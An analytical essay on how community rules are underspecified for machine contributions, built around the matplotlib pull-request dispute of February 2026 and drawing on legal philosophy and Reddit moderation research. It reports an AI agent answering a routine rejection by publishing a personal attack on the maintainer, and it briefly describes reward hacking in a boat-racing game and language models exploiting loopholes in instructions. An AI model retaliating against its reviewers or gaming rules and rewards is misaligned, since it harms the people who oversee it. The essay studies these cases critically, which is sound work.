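# When machines keep a community's written rules and are still unwelcome

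## Contributions that keep the written rules and are still refused

Software projects, discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and online encyclopedias publish rules about what people may contribute. Their members also have unwritten expectations of one another. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce code and prose that meets many of the published rules, including those on courtesy, but communities often still reject it. One explanation is that the rules never described what the communities wanted, and nobody noticed while only people were following them. Another is that people dislike machines. A dispute at a software project in February 2026 shows why it is hard to choose between the two.

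### The matplotlib pull request

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month, according to Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is one of its maintainers, the volunteers who review and accept changes to the code. To propose a change, a contributor opens a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a maintainer merges or closes it. On 10 February 2026, an AI agent, a language model that takes actions on a computer by itself, opened pull request 31132 from an account named MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running such agents that had been released a few weeks earlier.

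The pull request proposed a small change to how matplotlib joins lists of numbers into a table. It replaced some uses of `column_stack`, a function from the number-handling library NumPy, with other NumPy functions that can do the same job faster. It cited a benchmark in which the time fell from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, a cut of 36 percent. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own log of the work, a script first replaced all 52 uses of the function in 20 files. The project's automatic tests failed almost at once, because the faster functions handle arrays of mixed dimensions differently. The agent then reduced the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

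Shambaugh closed it. He wrote that the account's website described its owner as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors", as Mossdorf reported in *WTF*.

An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and wanted improvements, and this one was labelled "good first issue". Projects put that label on easy tasks so that newcomers can learn how to prepare a change, how to answer a reviewer and where to ask for help. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself and had left it undone on purpose. In a follow-up post, he explained that writing up the issue, describing the fix and running the benchmarks had taken him longer than making the change would have. The agent therefore saved the project no work, and it used up a task that the maintainers had prepared for a beginner.

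In the pull request's thread, Tim Hoffmann, another core developer, wrote, "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code," a line Fuqua singles out in *The Agentic Smack-Down*. An agent can produce any number of changes with little effort, but a handful of volunteers must still read every one. According to Fuqua's summary, the project wanted a person to check the code before it reached the maintainers; Hoffmann was not asking for a ban on AI help.

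Shambaugh added a longer reply in the same thread for the agent and any others that might later process the page. He wrote that speed is one goal among many, along with review burden, trust, communication and community health. The community had consisted entirely of humans until a few weeks earlier, he explained, and "our norms and policies are designed with that in mind". He expected the policies to change as AI became more reliable, and asked agents to respect them in the meantime.

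By then the agent had published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it from the thread. The agent used Shambaugh's record of contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, arguing that his own 25 percent speed-up had been fine while a machine's 36 percent speed-up was unwelcome. It blamed the refusal on insecurity and prejudice. In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) restated the complaint as a principle: "Open source is supposed to be about code quality, not contributor identity." The agent then apologized and promised to read project guidelines more carefully before contributing.

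The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reported that he had wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human intervention, and that he maintained he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an unsupervised OpenClaw agent could plausibly behave this way but pointed out that an owner can easily prompt one to do so. The attack made the case famous, but it came after the refusal and so cannot have been a reason for it.

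### Rules, norms, purposes and the people who apply them

A *written rule* is a requirement that a community has published, such as one in a forum's guidelines or a project's contribution policy. A *norm* is an expectation about conduct that members hold each other to, whether or not it is written down. Matplotlib's pull request form has a box to tick for having tested new code, so testing is both a norm and a written rule. If matplotlib's developers also expected experienced programmers to leave the beginners' tasks to beginners, that was an unwritten norm.

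The *purpose* of a rule is the value or goal it serves. Tests, for example, keep the library from breaking, and easy issues bring in people who may stay. *Compliance* means meeting the wording of every written rule in force at the time. A contribution can therefore comply with a rule and still defeat its purpose, as when a programmer who must supply a test supplies one that checks nothing.

*Moderators* are the people, often unpaid, who apply a community's rules and remove what breaks them. Forums usually have dedicated moderators, while at matplotlib the maintainers moderate as well as review code. Much of the work requires discretion. For example, Shambaugh told the agent that personal attacks like the ones in its post would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off because nobody had dealt with such a case before and he wanted to see how it developed.

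Language models are good at following a community's written rules. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then train it further on people's judgements about which of its answers are better, and often on written principles as well. People tend to prefer answers that are courteous, well organised and responsive to instructions, so the finished model writes that way by default. It can also work through a long list of requirements that a human newcomer would skim. The description of pull request 31132 included a rationale, benchmarks, a list of the files it touched and a note on when the replacement was safe, and Fuqua judged it competent "by any surface reading".

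An agent's default behavior is only a tendency. OpenClaw keeps each agent's personality in a text file that both the owner and the agent can edit. The standard version includes the instructions to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking". Shambaugh suspected that lines like these could have led the agent to answer a routine refusal with a personal attack, but admitted that he could not know.

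### The argument from refusal

Cases like this one invite an argument with four premises:

1. The contribution satisfies every written rule.
2. Competent members of the community reject it.
3. Their rejection is neither a mistake nor mere prejudice.
4. The best explanation of the rejection is a standard that the written rules do not state.

The conclusion is that the rules were *underspecified*: they let through something that competent members would turn away on reflection.

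Each premise rules out a different explanation of the refusal. If the contribution broke a written rule, that rule explains the refusal without any unstated standard. If only bystanders objected, the refusal is little evidence about the community. If the members were confused, or hostile to machines as such, the rules may have been complete and the members at fault. The last premise is an inference to the best explanation, so it holds only as long as no rival explanation does better. An unstated standard is also easy to invent after the event, so there is reason to look for signs of it from before the machine arrived.

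### What the matplotlib case supports

Competent members clearly rejected the pull request. One maintainer closed it, a second core developer defended the closing at length, and the project later wrote the same outcome into its guide. Opinion outside the project was more divided. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Those readers had mostly not seen the thread and did not have to review the code. Still, defining a competent member as one who agrees with the maintainers would be circular.

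It is much harder to settle whether the pull request kept every written rule. Some people at the time thought it obviously had not. Larson (2026) wrote in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that matplotlib publishes a clear policy on generative AI and that whoever was behind the pull request had ignored it. Shambaugh said a policy already in place required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

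The wording was less clear than that, and it kept changing. In an early version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, the maintainers only asked people to "be wary" of posting AI output as comments and to understand any change they had made with AI help. By 21 November 2025, the date of a surviving copy, they had banned posting AI output as comments. Contributors who used AI as an aid had to understand the change fully and be able to explain why it was correct. They also had to add something from their own competence, since feeding an input to an AI and posting the result "is not of value to the project". The November text does not mention agents or use the phrase "human in the loop".

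Matplotlib's policy had gained another sentence by 23 February 2026, when the developers of NuttX, an open-source operating system, were voting on whether to adopt it as their own. The version they were considering, preserved in an email exchange with Laczen (2026), makes it "strictly forbidden" to post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents. Matplotlib's maintainers therefore added that prohibition between late November and late February. The two copies don't show whether it was already in force when the agent turned up on 10 February or was a response to the agent.

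If the prohibition was already there, the pull request broke an explicit rule and can't be said to have kept the written rules. If it was not, the pull request still fits poorly with the November text. The owner wanted to see what the agent would do without human intervention, so presumably no person understood the change and was ready to explain it. Even if the agent's own explanation counts, it contains a mistake. Rathbun lists a recipe for each of three cases, and the one for joining two tables is wrong. Given two tables, each with three rows and two columns, `column_stack` sets them side by side and returns three rows and four columns. The recipe in the log stacks one on top of the other and then swaps rows for columns, which returns two rows and six columns. The nine replacements in the pull request passed the tests, so the error may never have reached matplotlib's code, but a rule about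 full understanding is meant to catch this kind of gap.

When Shambaugh closed the pull request, he cited the discussion under the original issue, which reserved the task for people. The maintainers had published this restriction, but only where someone working on that task would look, so it is debatable whether it counts as a written rule. Shambaugh thought that reading either the guide or the comments would have been enough to warn the agent off.

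Matplotlib is therefore a weak example of compliance. The pull request passed the automatic tests, had a proper description and referenced the issue it addressed. Beyond that, one can claim at most that the November guide had no sentence plainly directed at a contributor with no human behind it.

The charge of prejudice deserves an answer, because Shambaugh's closing comment was about the sender and did not mention the code. The maintainers did have reasons that do not depend on disliking machines. They had set the task aside to teach somebody, and in Shambaugh's view the effort was wasted on an agent that would not be around for long. They also had little time for review. Both reasons would count equally against a human who had the same effect. Suppose a professional programmer had taken the issue, finished it in five minutes and never come back. If the maintainers would have closed that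 pull request too, their objection was to the effect, but if they would have merged it, they refused the agent's partly because of who sent it. The November guide slightly supports the view that they would have merged it, since it describes easy issues as "particularly suited for new contributors" and welcomes contributions of every kind. Even then, "prejudice" seems the wrong word for a rule of thumb based on how agents have been affecting reviewers' time. The rule is cruder than judging each change separately, but it can be useful when there are few reviewers.

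The maintainers later re-examined the speed-up and decided that it was too fragile, and too dependent on the particular machine, to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code whoever had sent it. A reader commenting under Shambaugh's follow-up post objected that a human beginner would have wasted the same effort, and that a refusal on technical grounds would have avoided the whole quarrel. Another replied that a beginner would at least have received feedback to learn from. Both seem right. The maintainers reached their technical verdict after the closing, so it cannot have been their reason for it. But the verdict undermines the claim that the community rejected a good change to protect its values, and it suggests that the real mistake came earlier, when the project advertised a task it turned out not to want done.

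In this case, the label on the issue supports the claim about an unstated standard better than the AI policy does. In November 2025, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* described good first issues by their difficulty, as well documented and not requiring a deep understanding of the library. It didn't explain what the project gained from these issues or ask anyone to avoid them. It did advise newcomers to ask themselves, "Can I independently submit a PR [pull request] in 1-2 weeks?", a question better suited to a student working in their free time than to a program that can finish the same day. By June 2026, the maintainers had rewritten the passage to explain that these issues are meant to bring in newcomers with a genuine interest who may go on taking part, and to warn that the project will close AI-generated pull requests on them. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, another scientific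 Python library, also forbids AI on easy issues, on the ground that the value of such work lies in a human learning by doing.

The teaching purpose predated the dispute. Hoffmann appealed to it in the thread, and Larson, writing within two days of the pull request, treated it as common knowledge that maintainers leave such issues undone to give new people a way in. Shambaugh's write-up of the issue is better evidence, because he wrote it before any agent appeared and it made sense only if somebody was going to learn from it. This evidence does not show whether the purpose had always excluded machines or whether the maintainers decided that in February.

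The case does not isolate this standard, because the maintainers had several reasons to refuse, each sufficient on its own, and at least one was partly in writing. If the agent had picked an ordinary issue, the maintainers would probably still have closed the pull request under their AI policy, and the purpose of the label would never have come up. Developers of similar projects also disagree about which standard is at stake. In the discussion *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, one participant preferred a policy on automated tools in general to one on AI, and would close such contributions simply as low-effort work.

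People still disagreed after the missing rule was written down. Laczen accepted that projects should reject careless machine-made changes, but objected that the sentence about bots and agents also excludes a reasonable arrangement in which an AI writes the change, a person reviews it and a bot only submits it. Matteo Golin, who had called the NuttX vote, wanted the sentence kept unchanged because he thought automated submission had no human in the loop.

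## What it means for rules to be underspecified

The conclusion of the argument from refusal is that a community's rules were underspecified. Almost any rule will let through something unwelcome if people look long enough, so a loose definition of "underspecified" would cover nearly every rule. A useful definition has to include how often the rules fail and on what material.

### A definition

Let *R* be a community's written rules, taken together. Let *V* be the settled verdict of its competent members, meaning what they would decide about a contribution after looking at it properly and talking it over. Let *P* be a population of contributions, such as all the posts that reach a forum in a year, or all the pull requests that AI agents send to a project. Two shares matter:

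- *a*, the share of *P* that satisfies *R* and fails *V* (unwelcome contributions that the rules let through)
- *b*, the share of *P* that fails *R* and satisfies *V* (welcome contributions that the rules shut out)

*R* is underspecified for *V* on *P* if either *a* or *b* is more than negligible. What counts as negligible depends on how much harm a bad contribution does and how many such contributions the moderators can handle by hand.

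Some contributions have no settled verdict because competent members keep disagreeing about them, as the NuttX developers did about bots that submit reviewed code. These contributions count towards neither share, and if they make up most of *P*, the definition doesn't settle whether the rules are underspecified. The definition also doesn't require the verdict to be a good one. If the members of a forum turn away anyone who makes spelling mistakes but have never written this down, their rules are underspecified. The argument from refusal therefore needs its separate premise that the rejection is neither a mistake nor mere prejudice.

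The choice of *P* makes the biggest difference. Take a forum for people who repair old radios, whose only written rule is "be civil and stay on topic". Suppose that 0.5 percent of the posts people write are civil, on topic and still unwelcome, like those of a bore who recommends the same soldering iron to everyone. Suppose that 40 percent of the posts language models write are unwelcome in spite of being civil and on topic, because they offer plausible general advice that doesn't fit the radio in question. If machines write a share *m* of all posts, then

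*a* = (1 − *m*) × 0.005 + *m* × 0.4

When machines write 1 percent of the posts, *a* is about 0.9 percent and the members may not notice any change. When machines write 20 percent, *a* is 8.4 percent, or about one post in twelve. The rule and the members' opinion of each post are the same in both cases. The figures are invented, but they show how the same six words can be adequate for people and underspecified for machines.

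A community only needs rules that separate the good contributions it actually receives from the bad ones. Most people who take the time to write a civil answer about a humming transformer have dealt with one, so the forum never needed a rule requiring people to know the subject.

A claim of underspecification therefore means little until someone names the population of contributions, since a critic can always imagine a population on which a given rule fails. Matplotlib's pull request 31132 can't establish the claim by itself, because shares can't be measured from a single contribution. The pull request matters mainly as an early sample of what agents were starting to send.

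### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

The radio forum's rule has other faults that are easy to confuse with underspecification, such as ambiguity. "Topic" could mean the subject of the forum or the subject of the thread, so a post about the price of valves in a thread about a transformer is on topic for the forum but not for the thread. The moderators can fix this by choosing a meaning and writing it down, but that would not rule out the machine's advice, which is on topic in both senses.

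"Civil" is also vague. A friendly greeting is civil and a string of insults is not, but no sharp line separates them, and "Did you even read the manual?" falls somewhere in between. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that some legal wording is vague all the way through, such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed. Vague rules can still work well if members agree about nearly every case that comes up. The radio forum's problem is not vagueness, because the machine's posts are clearly civil.

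The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the term *open texture* from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who meant that even a precise word can become vague when something unforeseen turns up. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that met every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then exploded; nobody would know what to call such a bird. Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has used the term as a synonym for vagueness.

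The radio forum could face a case like the exploding goldfinch. Suppose the moderators replace "be civil" with "do not insult other members", and for years nobody doubts who is a member. Then an AI agent opens an account, and somebody calls it a worthless heap of code. Whether that person broke the rule depends on whether the agent counts as a member, which the rule leaves unclear.

In this case, competent speakers of the language don't know whether the rule applies. They do know how the rules apply to the machine's polite but useless advice. The post is civil and on topic, but the members don't want it. Schauer calls the first problem linguistic open texture and the second legal open texture, in which "our language does not fail us but our law does".

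### Rules that fit their purposes badly

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the account of rules closest to the definition above. It treats a rule as a generalization with a justification behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for instance, exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive.

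On the radio forum, the rule about staying on topic might exist to keep threads useful to the next person whose radio has the same fault. Suppose a member posts a photograph to ask about varnish, and another member notices a live wire touching the metal chassis. Read strictly, the rule forbids warning the owner about the wire, so it is over-inclusive. It is also under-inclusive, because it permits a fifth reply that repeats the first four.

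Much of the trouble with machine contributions is under-inclusion in this sense, but underspecification differs from it in two ways. First, a rule is under- or over-inclusive relative to its own justification, while *V* can rest on any reason the members have, including reasons that no rule was written to serve. Second, a single case, however rare, can make a rule under-inclusive, whereas underspecification depends on how common such cases are in *P*. If every fifteen-year-old became an excellent driver, the driving age would be as clear as before, but it would exclude far more people for no good reason.

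Schauer also observes that correcting the two errors seems to take different amounts of authority. A restaurant owner who admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign is narrowing a rule. One who uses the same sign to turn away a bear is extending it, and has to answer the objection that the sign mentions only dogs. Schauer warns that this contrast does not always hold. Still, moderators who remove a civil, on-topic post are extending a rule, as the owner does with the bear, which may be part of why contributors accuse them of making up rules as they go.

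### Tacit knowledge

A rule may also be underspecified because the people who apply it can't put everything they know into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but usually can't explain how. The radio forum's moderators may tell friendly teasing from the start of a feud in the same way. If so, no rewording of "be civil" would let a stranger apply it exactly as they do.

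Tacit knowledge can therefore make rules underspecified, but members may also never have bothered to write down a rule they could easily state, such as "Don't diagnose a fault you have never seen."

People often notice an expectation of this easier kind only when somebody violates it. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied such expectations with breaching experiments, in which the experimenter deliberately breaks one. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) reprints an example in which a woman tells the experimenter, a member of her car pool, that she had a flat tyre the day before. The experimenter asks what she means. She looks stunned and then answers angrily, ending with "What a crazy question!"

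She could probably have explained, if pressed, that people who share a language don't ask each other what a flat tyre is. Her first reaction was anger all the same. A moderator's irritable refusal may likewise rest on a norm that the moderator could put into words a week later, so failing to give a reason on the spot is weak evidence that the norm is tacit in Polanyi's stronger sense. (The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by how far anyone could make it explicit.)

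### No vehicles in the park

A contribution can keep a rule and defeat its purpose only if the purpose is separate from the rule. Hart and Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, disagreed about whether it is separate in a 1958 debate in the *Harvard Law Review*.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He argued that general words like "vehicle" have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. An ordinary car is in the core, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra, where the wording doesn't settle whether the rule applies and somebody has to choose.

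A good judge decides whether a park's ban on vehicles covers an unclear case by considering what the ban should achieve. A bad judge picks some features of an ordinary car, such as travelling on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, and treats them as the definition of a vehicle. He then has to ban electric toy cars and admit bicycles, regardless of the effect on the park.

Hart nevertheless refused to count the purpose as part of the rule, for two reasons. First, he thought it plainer to say that laws are "incurably incomplete" and that judges complete them by looking to social aims. Second, he wrote that although there may be borderlines, "there must first be lines". If the aims were part of the rule, every case would look as open as those in the penumbra, and a judge could reconsider even the ordinary car.

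Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it is an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

Fuller's second example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who is sitting upright and snoring while he waits for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as worded. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the other man and released the passenger would have been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expected the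 answer to be no.

Fuller thought that judges rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases. They exclude a noisy car without thinking because it would defeat the rule whether the aim was quiet or safety. To show how little words determine on their own, he offered the fragment "All improvements must be promptly reported to ...". If the sentence ends with "the head nurse", the improvements are in patients' health, and if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority", they are more likely to be buildings. Readers choose between the two by asking what such a rule could be for.

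Hart thinks a rule's purpose helps people decide cases the rule doesn't settle, while Fuller thinks the purpose is part of what the rule means. On the radio forum, Hart would say that the rule plainly allows the machine's polite, on-topic and useless answer, and that a moderator who deletes it has added a rule. Fuller would say the moderator may be applying the existing rule, whose purpose was always to help people mend radios.

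Whether a rule includes its purpose affects the first premise of the argument from refusal, that the contribution satisfies every written rule. If it does, a contribution that defeats a rule's purpose breaks the rule, and the premise is false in the cases that matter. Defining compliance as meeting the wording means siding with Hart. The choice is practical, because a definition that includes the purpose in the rule leaves no way to describe a gap between them.

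Schauer has a good answer to Fuller's doubt that anybody can apply a rule's wording without thinking about its purpose. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle in ordinary English. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have mentioned the rule about vehicles. The words therefore carry enough meaning on their own for people to see that they conflict with the purpose. Schauer prefers the station example because a truck on a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, while the snoring passenger is clearly asleep.

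According to Schauer, Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could use a rule's purpose instead of its wording to separate core from penumbra, but not that it must. The same is probably true of online communities. Some moderators follow the letter of a rule and others its spirit, and one has to look at how a community decides cases to know which kind it has.

A rule's purpose can also fail to settle a case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that rule-makers' aims are partly unsettled because they cannot foresee every combination of facts. The people who made the park rule had decided that peace and quiet was worth the loss of cars, but not whether it was worth disappointing children with electric toy cars, because nobody had raised the question. Matplotlib's maintainers may have been in this position when an agent took an issue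 meant for beginners. Do people in that position discover what their rule required, or decide it on the spot? Ludwig Wittgenstein's and Saul Kripke's work on rule-following makes that further question harder to answer.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and contract lawyers have studied the same problem in agreements between two parties. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

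Contracts have such gaps because people cannot think of everything, and because working out, drafting and enforcing more terms costs money. Some terms would also be useless because they depend on facts a court could not observe or verify.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, argue that the designers of AI systems face the same limits. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think errors like this are routine and largely unavoidable.

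Their main example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for the breakage or fire her, that other people would criticize her, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers say her contract has *implied terms*, which come from the surrounding law and culture.

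These terms depend on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody will care if the vase breaks. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they will care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that programming a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conclude that the machine needs to be able to predict what the community would treat as wrong, and that it must count that against an action when deciding what to do.

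The robot is a poor comparison for current language models, which have learned from a huge amount of writing about breakages, manners and blame and would almost certainly recommend walking around the vase. The point about consequences applies better. An agent with an anonymous account has no career to protect, and nobody knows whether it can feel ashamed. Even if it can predict what the community would condemn, that prediction may not restrain it the way it would restrain a person.

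The parties to a contract can also expect a neutral court to settle what the contract leaves unspecified, whereas the moderators who interpret a forum's rules often wrote them and have to live with the result. An outsider therefore has more reason to suspect the moderators of bias. The agent at matplotlib made that accusation within hours.

### Innocent compliance and loopholes

Unlike the robot that breaks the vase, people who exploit a loophole know that someone minds. *Loopholes*, a paper on intentional misunderstanding by the psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, describes a child who was told that it was time to put the tablet down. The child put it down on the table and went on watching the film.

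The earlier paper *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) proposed that people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's and they are also under pressure to cooperate. In its survey of 260 parents about 425 children, such behavior was common and varied. A workshop version of the study reports that it emerges at around five or six years of age. The evidence comes from parents, who may sometimes mistake an honest misunderstanding for cunning.

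Children and adults both expect a loophole to bring lighter consequences than open disobedience, which helps explain why people use them. In studies with 360 and 150 participants, *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged loopholes more leniently than open refusal when the matter was morally neutral, but about as harshly when it involved a moral wrong. If communities react the same way, they will show some leniency to a contributor who gets around a formatting rule but none to one who gets around a rule against harassment.

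Language models can exploit loopholes as well. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin told models to keep as many of an object as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Giving none was disobedience, giving several was ordinary compliance, and giving exactly one was a loophole, since "some" normally suggests more than one. The stronger models could spot and exploit such ambiguities, and those that did reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict between the two goals. Because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, the experiment shows that these models can exploit loopholes, but not how often they do so when nobody has given them a motive.

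A contribution that satisfies *R* and fails *V* shows that the rules are underspecified, whether its author complied innocently or was looking for loopholes, but the remedy depends on which it was. A contributor who complied innocently will probably accept an explanation of what the community wanted. One who was looking for loopholes already knew, and may treat a more detailed rule as something new to get around. The agent at matplotlib does not seem to have been looking for loopholes, at least before the refusal, since nothing suggests that it had noticed the restriction on the issue and looked for a way past it.

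### Reasons to leave rules incomplete

Communities could try to close the gaps by writing longer rules, but long rules take time to write and agree on, and newcomers may not read them.

Short rules also adapt better. Hart thought that people should not want a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance, because rule-makers would be deciding "in the dark" about situations they had never seen instead of waiting until they had the facts. Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, notes that Hart considered open texture an advantage for this reason. Legislatures often leave gaps deliberately. For instance, they require employers to provide a safe system of work and let a specialized agency determine what that means in each industry. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe similar contracts, in which the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more or to have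 a better-informed third party fill the gap.

A third reason is that people tend to game precise requirements. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that a fixed salary can be better, even though test scores are easy to measure. The radio forum would run the same risk if it required every answer to cite a page of the service manual. People would add citations to bad answers, and language models could do so easily.

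The drawback of incomplete rules is that somebody must use judgement where the wording doesn't settle a case. Schauer points out that a police officer enforcing a limit of 55 miles an hour only has to measure speed, while one told to "ensure safe driving" has far more power over motorists. Clear rules also let people govern themselves. Schauer describes a family who arrive at the park in a pickup truck for a picnic, see the sign and turn around, without any official having to decide anything.

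For Schauer, a generalization works as a rule only if people give it weight even where it leads to the wrong result. Moderators who ignore a rule's wording whenever they dislike the outcome are treating it as a rule of thumb. According to DeCew's review of his book on the subject, Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. A case that fits a rule badly raises the question of whether to revise the rule or keep it.

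The answer depends partly on numbers. Let *N* be the number of contributions in a month, *k* the cost of dealing with an unwelcome one by hand, and *D* the monthly cost of a longer rule that would stop them, including the good contributions it would turn away. The short rule is worth keeping as long as

*N* × *a* × *k* < *D*

With 1,000 human posts a month, the radio forum's moderators have 5 unwelcome posts to judge individually. If machines add another 250 posts, the moderators have 105 to judge. The short rule may have been the right choice for 5 unwelcome posts and the wrong one for 105, even though nobody made a mistake in writing it. But the longer rule helps only if moderators can apply it to what they see, and a post seldom shows whether its author has ever repaired a radio.

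## How much of a community's norms its written rules contain

The radio forum is invented, but researchers have compared the rules of real forums with what moderators remove and what members reward. Most of this work concerns Reddit, a site of more than a million forums called *subreddits*, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. Reddit has a content policy for the whole site, and its users have written an informal guide to etiquette. Moderators can add rules for their own subreddit.

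### What the rules cover

Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, collected the rules of 1,000 subreddits picked at random from the 10,000 most popular. Only 523 had any rules, with an average of about seven. The researchers then trained a program to recognize whether a subreddit had rules and ran it on 100,000 subreddits, many of which had little activity. The program found rules in about a quarter of them.

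In the hand-checked sample, only 6 percent of the subreddits that seemed to be for a few friends had written rules. Friends presumably still expect things of each other, so a community without written rules can have plenty of norms.

Fiesler and colleagues sorted the 3,789 rules by hand into 24 overlapping types. Among the subreddits with rules, 45 percent had one about formatting, 40 percent had one about what kind of person to be (such as "be civil") and 39 percent had one about staying on topic. Only 13 percent had a rule against low-quality content. Moderators mostly seem to write rules for their own subreddit, such as r/otterable's "Your post must contain otters", since only 3 percent of the rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit.

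A count of rules can't show how many norms are missing from them. That takes evidence about the norms from somewhere else.

### Norms inferred from removed comments

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, looked for that evidence in moderators' decisions. Their method had five steps:

1. From May 2016 to March 2017, they saved comments as people posted them and checked each one again a day later. If a moderator had removed a comment, its text was gone from Reddit, but the researchers still had their copy. They kept 2.8 million removed comments, from the 100 subreddits with the most removals.
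2. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on the removed comments and an equal number that moderators had left up.
3. They ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million comments. Each result was a guess at whether the moderators of one subreddit would have removed a comment if someone had posted it there.
4. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree. This produced six groups, of 3 to 43 subreddits each, and four subreddits that stood alone.
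5. They picked out the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove, those that mainly one group would remove, and those that only one of the four isolated subreddits would remove. Another program sorted each set into topics. Three people then read ten comments from each topic and tried to name the norm that the comments had broken.

Researchers named 8 norms that held across nearly all the subreddits, 21 that held within a group of subreddits and 15 that were local to one. Most of the site-wide norms are unsurprising, such as those against personal attacks, racist slurs and abuse of moderators.

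Many of the other norms would be hard to guess. In one group of 18 subreddits, moderators tended to remove comments that only said thank you. In a group of 43, they tended to remove comments that hedged too much. The moderators of r/AskReddit, a general question forum, removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade it. Some of these norms forbid behavior that is polite almost anywhere else, so a contributor who relied on good manners would break them.

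Chandrasekharan and colleagues write that most of the norms they found do not overlap with written rules. The tables they cite as evidence list norms and example comments but not the subreddits' rules, so readers can't check the proportion. At least one local norm, r/askscience's norm against personal anecdotes, was also a written rule.

The classifiers were also fairly weak, with an average F1 score of 71 percent. F1 combines the share of removals a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. When half the comments in a test are removals, a program that flags every comment scores 67 percent by the usual formula. The three readers could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. Some may be noise from the classifiers, and others may reflect norms that an outsider doesn't know enough to recognize.

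The researchers also point out that a study of removals can't detect what they call "passive norms". These are norms that nobody in a subreddit has ever broken, so moderators have never had to enforce them. On the radio forum, "Don't diagnose a fault you have never seen" could be a passive norm until machines arrive.

### Whether the rules help to predict removals

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, used the same removed comments for a more direct test. They asked ChatGPT which comments moderators had removed, using 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. Its average F1 score was 0.70 when they told it only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when they added the official rules. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, scored 0.81 after they trained it on each subreddit's past decisions.

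Kim and colleagues give two explanations. About 70 percent of violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT recognizes without seeing the rules. For many of the more specific violations, the official rules don't contain the criteria that moderators actually use.

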